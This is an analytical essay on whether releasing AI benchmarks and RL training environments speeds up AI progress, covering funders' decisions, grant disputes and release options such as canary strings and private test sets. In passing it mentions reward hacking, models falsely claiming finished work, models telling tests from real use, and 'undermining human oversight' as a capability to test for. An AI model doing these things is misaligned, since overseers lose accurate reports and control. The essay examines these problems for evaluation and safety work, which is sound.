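Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Public and private benchmarks did not differ noticeably in saturation, but only four were private. After adjusting for age, the researchers found no significant link between saturation and a benchmark's popularity, measured either by citations or by how often developers reported the benchmark.

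The study did not find that popular benchmarks saturate sooner, as they should if attention strongly drove progress. This is slight evidence against a large steering effect. But nearly all the benchmarks in the sample were already well known, so the study could not compare benchmarks that developers noticed with those they ignored. It also measured saturation by how closely the top five models bunch together, not by how quickly they improved.

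A more promising approach is to estimate general progress and look for improvement beyond it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from up to ten of its other scores, using only data from earlier models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one estimate of capability and leaves out systems that developers tuned heavily for one of them. If a model's other scores predict 30% on the Remote Labor Index but it gets 41%, the extra 11 points might be due to steering, especially if models from before October 2025 showed no similar excess. Researchers could check by running those older models on the same projects. This method would miss any steering that improved all skills equally.

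Researchers could also compare domains with and without a benchmark. They would need a private test in each domain, given before and after one group's benchmarks became public. The estimated effect is

(change in domains with a public benchmark) − (change in domains without one)

If scores rose by 12 points in domains with a public benchmark and by 9 points in domains without one, the estimated effect of the benchmarks would be 3 points. That estimate could be misleading because evaluators tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve anyway. It could also be misleading if labs moved staff from the domains without benchmarks to those with them. If this raised scores by 2 points in one group and lowered them by 2 in the other, it would add 4 points to the estimate without changing total progress.

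Choosing the domains at random would solve the first problem. An institute with 20 finished benchmarks could publish ten at random and keep the other ten secret for a year, while testing every new model on all 20. Nobody appears to have tried this. Such an experiment could detect only large effects. If yearly gains had a standard deviation of 15 points across domains, the average gains of the two groups would have to differ by about 13 points to be distinguishable from chance. Adjusting for general progress might cut the standard deviation to 5 points and the detectable difference to about 4.

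Much smaller effects would still matter. The 0.1% faster pace considered earlier would bring almost nine extra hours of progress a year, but if scores normally rose by 30 points a year, it would add only 0.03 points. No realistic experiment could detect such an effect, so evaluators will have to rely partly on judgment about what labs would have done anyway.

### When an outside benchmark can still be first

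Frontier labs have plenty of targets without outside help. They have internal tests, they can see what customers pay for and complain about, and they create public benchmarks themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, which tests models on professional work from 44 occupations, and released 220 of its tasks. Labs therefore already had a public measure of paid work when the Remote Labor Index appeared a month later, although GDPval mostly asks for documents such as reports and spreadsheets, while the index uses whole freelance projects. OpenAI has also invested in developing FrontierMath, as Truong and colleagues point out, so even that benchmark is not fully independent of the labs.

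Benchmarks that target skills the market already demands are therefore easy to replace. If SWE-bench had never appeared, labs would still have wanted to sell coding agents, and another coding benchmark would probably have taken its place. But SWE-bench could have changed the timing and which aspects of coding developers worked on first.

An outside benchmark is more likely to come before labs' own tests when labs want something but have no good way to measure it, as with search in 1992. Labs now lack a good measure of how well a program is designed, and a convincing public score for it could give them all a new target at once. An outsider could also be first with a small test that needs little compute, like CIFAR-10, which would let university groups develop methods that labs later adopt. A surprising result on a trusted test can also convince sceptics, but this matters less now that labs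 and investors already spend billions of dollars on agents.

Tests of skills that are dangerous but unprofitable will probably steer labs less, because a high score doesn't help sell a model and may bring unwelcome attention. Some dangerous skills are also valuable, such as finding weaknesses in software or automating AI research. Labs already have strong reasons to pursue those skills, so an outside test is likely to add little unless it measures something their internal tests miss.

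Few benchmarks become standard, so the effects of individual releases can differ greatly from the average. As a rough guess, suppose one release in 50 becomes a major target and brings the skill it measures forward by two weeks, while the other 49 have no effect. The average gain is then almost seven hours per release, about 40 times the yearly direct gain from 1,000 tasks in a crowded domain. An evaluator can often tell in advance if a benchmark could become a major target by checking whether labs already report a similar score in their launch documents and whether customers would pay for the skill it measures.

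## What funders and evaluators have decided about paying for and releasing environments

Funders and evaluators had to decide what to fund and publish before anyone could measure these effects. They debated those decisions most openly in 2023 and 2024, when agents still failed at most practical work and hardly anyone sold environments.

### Christiano's case for openness

In 2023, Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The team asked him to explain publicly why he thought it should share more of its agent tasks, the software for running them, test results, and accounts of what agents did well and badly. He also thought the team should share small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from their results.

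Christiano's main concern was that AI would take people by surprise. Developers who underestimate a model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond to what they believe AI can do. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

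He gave several reasons for thinking the downside was small. Many people were already building AI as fast as they could, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. People who worked with models every day already knew what the models could do, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Good ideas also tended to appear in several places at once. For example, within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, users independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning.

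Christiano also guessed that an extra day for safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. By that estimate, if sharing information loses a day now and claw-back recovers half a day in that later period, the two effects cancel out.

He worried even less about speeding up agents. He expected developers to build them from readable steps, with a model writing a plan, carrying out one part at a time and leaving a record people could check. Such agents could reach a given level of ability with a smaller, less opaque model, which he thought would make them safer.

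### Whether his case survives the rise of RL

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed about how developers would build agents. He expected them to train models end to end on complicated environments, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model. He considered this one of the worst routes for safety. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make only a marginal difference to what agents could do. He had also written that agents might become about as useful as people before reward hacking became serious.

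Habryka's forecast was much closer. Kourabi and Patel attribute a year and a half of OpenAI's progress to work after the initial training on text, including far more RL. In a 2026 talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Zhan describes labs as "budgeting billions" for environments. Buyers now treat resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality. Christiano was right that readable reasoning would remain useful. For example, OpenAI's auditors learned from GPT-5.2's written reasoning that it remembered a Django release note.

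The argument that faster progress in agents would be fairly harmless is therefore much weaker now. One commenter pointed out, and Christiano agreed, that the argument about public understanding doesn't depend on it. Habryka himself thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

Christiano expected information to speed up progress by attracting investment and by helping researchers see what to improve. RL adds a third way that he did not count, because labs can now train directly on published tasks. They can't train on a table of results, so the case for publishing results is stronger than the case for publishing tasks.

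A rough calculation shows how much the two decisions can differ. Suppose that sharing everything causes 1 unit of harm and 5 to 10 units of benefit, as Christiano guessed. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that results and methods account for 80% of the benefit and 40% of the harm, and the tasks account for the rest.

| What the evaluator publishes | Benefit | Cost without training use | Cost if training use triples the tasks' share |
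|---|---|---|---|
| Results and methods | 4 to 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tasks and graders as well, extra effect | 1 to 2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Publishing results is clearly worthwhile in both cases. Publishing the tasks is worthwhile in the first case but doubtful in the second. A tripling is unlikely for ordinary bug fixing, where a lab with 100,000 or more tasks gains less than two hours a year from another thousand. A tripling is much more plausible for a skill that labs want and have few tasks for.

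The benefit may also have shrunk since 2023. Christiano expected information to matter most over the following few years, because dangerous capabilities would become more obvious.

### How a funder consulted the field

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023, she wanted to offer grants for better measurements of what AI agents could do in the real world. She believed this would bring superhuman AI closer, but that the benefits outweighed the harm.

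She was worried about the "unilateralist's curse". If many people could each take a risky step, the most optimistic may take it even when most of the others think it harmful. To check whether this applied to her, she surveyed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing extreme risks from AI. She chose people she expected to have independent views and tried to include academics, lab employees, policy researchers and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism about AI. She asked respondents to name any groups she had missed, and nobody did.

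Thirty people answered. Leaving aside whether Cotra could do something better with her time, 11 were positive about the grants, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and nobody was firmly negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, as only 16 liked the plan immediately and 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour, a bare majority. The choice of people is a bigger limitation, because Cotra selected them herself from a field in which many people build or use evaluations. The published names include Christiano, who is married to Cotra, and Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic. Cotra disclosed the marriage and barred Christiano's evaluations team from applying.

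Some of the reservations still look reasonable. Nate Soares of MIRI, who answered "no idea", feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security. He saw no workable plan for what to do once a test showed that a model was dangerous, and would have preferred work on hard limits on AI capabilities. Habryka leaned positive, provided the money did not fund much research into making agents more capable. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project to train a leading model on many game environments, but probably good to fund experiments costing less than about $1 million.

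The survey supports Cotra's decision to offer the grants in 2023. It is weak evidence about what evaluators should publish now, because she asked about funding measurement in general, not about releasing environments that labs could use for RL.

### What the $25 million paid for

Open Philanthropy opened the call in November 2023 and closed it in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. It expected grants of $300,000 to $3 million each. Applicants had to build a set of tasks for agents and test at least one agent on it. The funder excluded projects that mainly aimed to build better agents, but it allowed small improvements needed for a fair test.

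In its call for benchmark proposals, Open Philanthropy favoured realistic work, with some tasks hard enough to take an expert several hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, and suggested partial credit and tasks of varying difficulty to achieve this. Those features make a benchmark more informative, but also more useful for RL. But Open Philanthropy was also willing to fund benchmarks with only 10 or 20 tasks, expensive runs and human graders, which would make them poor training material.

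The funder's slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023), note that researchers could reduce some of the risks by not releasing their benchmarks. The presenter personally thought that, for most benchmarks, the benefits of agreement about capabilities and better governance would outweigh the harm from faster AI progress.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that the UK and US AI safety institutes had used several benchmarks from the call to test leading models before release. The tests it cited for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 included Cybench, a set of hacking exercises whose hardest tasks take people days. Open Philanthropy had given Stanford University $2,937,000 for a cybersecurity benchmark led by Percy Liang, whose group built Cybench. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), which tests agents on work inside an imitation software company, also lists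 an Open Philanthropy grant as a source of funding.

Public benchmarks gave governments tests that they would otherwise have had to find or build, but these uses do not show how much difference the tests made. Both models went on sale, so the benefit depends largely on what governments and developers would have done if the results had been alarming, which was Soares's worry.

### The dispute over grants to agent builders

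In 2024, a critic complained that at least two of Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants had gone to professors who were also building agents. One grant gave $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote SWE-bench. The other gave $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based work led by Graham Neubig. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded a company developing OpenDevin, an open-source software engineering agent.

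The funder had anticipated part of this complaint. It told applicants that most of their effort should go into measurement, but that a good benchmark would also take some work on agents, because a weak agent makes a model look less capable than it is.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written widely on existential risk, replied that people can do both helpful and harmful work, and that it may be right to fund more of the helpful work. Funders can also check fairly easily whether a grantee has produced a good benchmark. He thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a label, since some kinds of capability work could be very good and others very bad.

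More generally, Cotton-Barratt argued that developers without a new benchmark to aim at would probably have aimed at a comparable one, while people trying to understand AI would not otherwise have had the information it offers. He was still mildly sceptical of the grants, because he expected most projects of this kind to produce something underwhelming.

The asymmetry holds where labs have good private tests and outsiders have none, as may be true of AI research skills. It is weaker where the public already has plenty of benchmarks. The public learns little from a sixth test of bug fixing that it didn't learn from the first five, so neither labs nor the public would lose much without it. The asymmetry can reverse when an evaluator invents a new way to grade valuable work, because labs may get a reward signal they badly wanted while the public gets only one more score.

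The critic has a stronger example from 2025. Open Philanthropy had given the University of California, Berkeley, $739,866 for Koushik Sen's team to build a software engineering benchmark using its Repository2Environment (R2E) framework. Jain and colleagues, including Sen, built R2E-Gym explicitly to train agents, and their paper credits the R2E grant. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to imitate 3,321 of Claude's successful attempts. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 34.4%. Their agent was based on OpenHands, formerly called OpenDevin. *SWE-smith*, the bug-generating project, also acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but does not identify the Open Philanthropy grant.

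Money intended for measurement therefore helped pay for training material. The rule against projects that mainly improve agents did not prevent this, because a team can build training sets and benchmarks with much the same tools. The effect on frontier labs was probably modest. Under the earlier assumptions for a crowded domain, a lab with 100,000 coding tasks would gain about 14 hours a year from R2E-Gym's 8,135 tasks. Developers with fewer tasks would gain more, and the published method could matter more than the tasks.

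A funder that wants to avoid this outcome could ask the team in advance what it will publish and whether it plans to train on its own tasks. The funder could also require the team to get separate approval before using the grant to produce a training set.

### A narrower call in 2025

Open Philanthropy made its next call for benchmarks more selective. It asked for tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, attacking computer networks, adapting to hostile environments and undermining human oversight. It preferred tests of specific dangerous skills, such as hacking, to tests of the general skills behind them, such as coding. Grants would typically range from $200,000 to $5 million.

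It also asked applicants to keep a representative private test set and to compare models' scores on the public and private parts. The comparison helps reveal memorised answers, but it doesn't stop labs from training on the public part, which could raise scores on both.

The new focus reduces spending in crowded domains, where people would learn little from another benchmark. But it also moves money towards skills where any acceleration would do the most harm. Open Philanthropy noted that developers have strong economic reasons to improve their models at AI research. Releasing environments for AI research therefore requires more caution than releasing ordinary coding tasks, even if labs already have many such environments of their own.

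In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Ngo (2024) raises a different doubt about such tests. He thinks that evaluations of automated AI research worry only people who already believe AI could be catastrophic, while tests of hacking or deception draw on widespread fears. One reader disagreed, and the claim is hard to check without asking policymakers. If Ngo is right, a public environment for AI research is less useful than Christiano's argument assumes. Ngo also argues that a safety evaluation should be tied to a clear response. Before building a test, an evaluator could therefore ask a government or lab to commit to a response, and treat a refusal as a reason to build something else.

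### Critics who want labs kept away from the tests

One critic took a stricter view in 2025, arguing that evaluations of general capabilities are harmful by default unless evaluators make sure that labs never have direct access to them. The critic was replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had defended public evaluations in *My pitch for the AI Village*. The AI Village is a project in which several agents work on open-ended goals while the public watches. Kokotajlo hoped that public attention would lead to more evidence about AI, which would in turn attract more attention. The critic feared that the project would produce software for running realistic tests on a large scale and inspire imitators with no interest in safety.

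Kokotajlo answered that he was trusting the public. He asked whether, if it is good to hide information about AI's abilities, he should also urge companies to stop reporting it. The critic replied that sharing what is already known about a model may be good, but a test that a company can easily run repeatedly also gives it a way to improve the model.

Distinguishing public demonstrations from environments is useful and fits how RL works. A demonstration may change people's minds without giving anyone a reward signal, while an environment with an automatic grader can supply thousands of rewards an hour. The objection therefore seems weak when applied to the AI Village, since long, open-ended projects with no fixed grader are hard to repeat. It applies much better to Terminal-Bench or R2E-Gym.

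The critic's condition is hard to meet in full. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send it the instructions over the internet, and an agent also sends back the contents of any files it opens. The lab could keep all of this. But the evaluator can keep the grader on its own computers, and a lab that has only the instructions must still write a grader before using them for RL.

Others object that the promised benefits have not arrived. Some campaigners say that no test result will persuade lawmakers without a public movement and specific policies behind it. Defenders reply that experts also need the results to judge what is happening, and that any rule that takes effect at a certain capability level requires a way to measure it. These replies support testing and publishing results, but they don't show that the tasks have to be public.

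*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls it dangerous to argue that someone else would do the work anyway. It compares research to a market, which becomes efficient only when many well-informed people compete hard. This was a good objection in early 2023, when few people were working on agents. By the same standard, it is now much weaker for coding and office work, where dozens of vendors compete. It still applies in markets with little competition, where an evaluator may be the only serious supplier.

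### "Safety-adjacent" environments

Some people who care about AI safety have considered selling labs environments that train models to be more honest or cautious. Habryka argued in 2025 that most of these environments would turn out to be ordinary training data. He gave the example of an environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia, which he would regard as a straightforward improvement in capability, even though its makers could say it helps with safety by reducing false statements. He allowed that a few kinds, such as those that train models to monitor other models, might be more interesting.

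Another researcher in the discussion thought such environments were good on balance. Current models often write insecure code or claim to have finished work that they have not, and it is hard to tell whether they were careless or trying to deceive. If training removed most of the careless cases, the remaining ones would be more suspicious, and developers could set automatic monitors to react to smaller signs of trouble. More honest models would also be more useful for safety research, where results are hard to check.

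The same researcher thought the main danger was making AI companies look safer than they are, which could prevent small failures that would have warned people. He expected this effect to be limited because companies would build the environments that most improve their image anyway.

Both sides accept that environments vary a great deal, so they disagree less than they seem to. A seller could test Habryka's claim by training a model on an environment and measuring how much its honesty on unrelated tasks and its general ability change. If honesty barely changed while scores for coding and web search rose, the safety label would be misleading. A simpler warning sign is that a customer would pay the same price if the seller never mentioned safety.

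Few companies that sell environments had come out of the AI safety community by late 2025. One participant counted two, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka replied that selling environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would follow within a year or two.

### Ways to release an environment

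An evaluator can publish only part of an environment, delay publication, or attach conditions to the release. Each choice limits a different use of the environment and creates a different obstacle for outsiders who want to check the work.

| Option | What it prevents | What developers can still do | Cost in outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | Train on the tasks and memorise the answers | None |
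| Private tasks, public design | Direct training on the tasks | Build similar tasks and aim at the published score | Outsiders can't check the graders |
| Delayed release | Training during the delay | Train afterwards | Outsiders find faults later |
| Canary string | Some accidental training | Train on the tasks deliberately | None |
| No-training terms | Training by developers who comply | Break the terms unseen, or build similar tasks | Very little |

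Full release makes the most sense in domains that already have many environments, where one more adds little to what a frontier lab has. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench and τ-bench because they could read the tests. The main drawback is that models can learn the answers, which makes the benchmark less useful.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues favour a compromise of **private tasks with a public design**. They separate a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) from its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so). The SAT, an American university admissions test, already works roughly this way. Its makers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

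Secret tests are harder to trust. Truong and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by Scale AI, which has also sold training data to AI developers. Such a company could favour its customers, and outsiders would struggle to notice. A government body may be easier to trust. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps its face recognition test images secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but publishes detailed results.

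A public design also helps developers somewhat. NVIDIA, for example, used a finance benchmark's categories to plan its training tasks. An evaluator can limit this help by describing the skills in general terms and releasing only a few sample tasks. To make up for the lost scrutiny, it can let independent reviewers inspect the rest in confidence. The reviewers should also try to cheat the graders, since faults in them are hard to spot by reading alone.

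**Delayed release** works best where labs' own supply is growing quickly. In the earlier example of a new domain, 1,000 public tasks sped up a lab with 5,000 tasks by about 5 days a year. If the lab's stock grew tenfold during a one-year delay, the gain would fall to about 12 hours. If the lab could also replace 80% of the release by then, instead of 30%, the gain would fall to about three and a half hours.

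Evaluators could also wait to release tasks until leading models solve nearly all of them. The tasks would then be almost useless for training those models, though still useful to developers further behind. But faults in the tasks would take longer to find while they stayed private. OpenAI took a year and a half to discover how many tasks in SWE-bench Verified were broken, even though the whole benchmark was public.

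**A canary string** is a long, unique sequence of characters that an evaluator puts in every file of a benchmark. A developer can search its training text for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can recite the string, it was probably trained on some of those files, or on pages that quote them. The method depends on developers running the search and on people who copy the tasks also copying the string. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, included a canary string, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

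A canary is even less useful against RL, because a developer who downloads an environment to train on it does so on purpose. It also can't protect material that was already public without one, such as Django's code and bug reports.

**No-training terms** in a licence or contract forbid deliberate training on an environment. They are most useful against large companies, which have reputations and money to lose, but outsiders can rarely see what a company trained on. The terms would be easier to enforce if labs disclosed which public environments they used. They also need to cover altered copies of the tasks, since a lab can easily have a model rewrite each one. Canaries and no-training terms take almost no effort to add and still let outsiders inspect the tasks, so evaluators who publish in full have little reason to omit them.

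A commenter on Christiano's argument suggested that evaluators could reduce competition over scores by publishing only the best result on each task across all the models they tested, without naming the model. The public would still learn what AI can do, but no lab could advertise that it had won. Buyers and regulators would lose information about individual models, so this suits tests of dangerous skills better than tests of products.

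### What METR, the UK institute and Epoch AI do

None of these three evaluators applies one rule to everything. METR has become more open since 2023, when its first public report on GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts and details of the agents. Christiano thought METR should eventually share much more. By early 2024 it had published sample tasks, software, and a standard format that lets research groups exchange tasks. Open Philanthropy noted that the UK institute was using the format. METR has since released the environments in RE-Bench, its test of AI research engineering, but it keeps most of the HCAST software tasks private and publishes the results. Releasing RE-Bench was the bolder choice, because labs want AI that is good at research engineering. But RE-Bench has only seven environments, so its graders and human results are probably more useful to a lab than its tasks.

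The UK's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is most open with its tools. Anyone can use Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and the public benchmarks that work with it. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on both public benchmarks, such as Cybench, and private tasks. Other evaluators can use the shared tools to repeat the public part of its work, but they have to trust the institute's results on the private tasks. That is easier because it is a government body that sells nothing to the labs.

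Epoch AI publishes scores on FrontierMath and a few sample problems but keeps most of the benchmark private. However, OpenAI paid for the work and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Many people learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI set aside others that OpenAI could not see. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept its promise, but Epoch AI can compare OpenAI's scores on the two sets.
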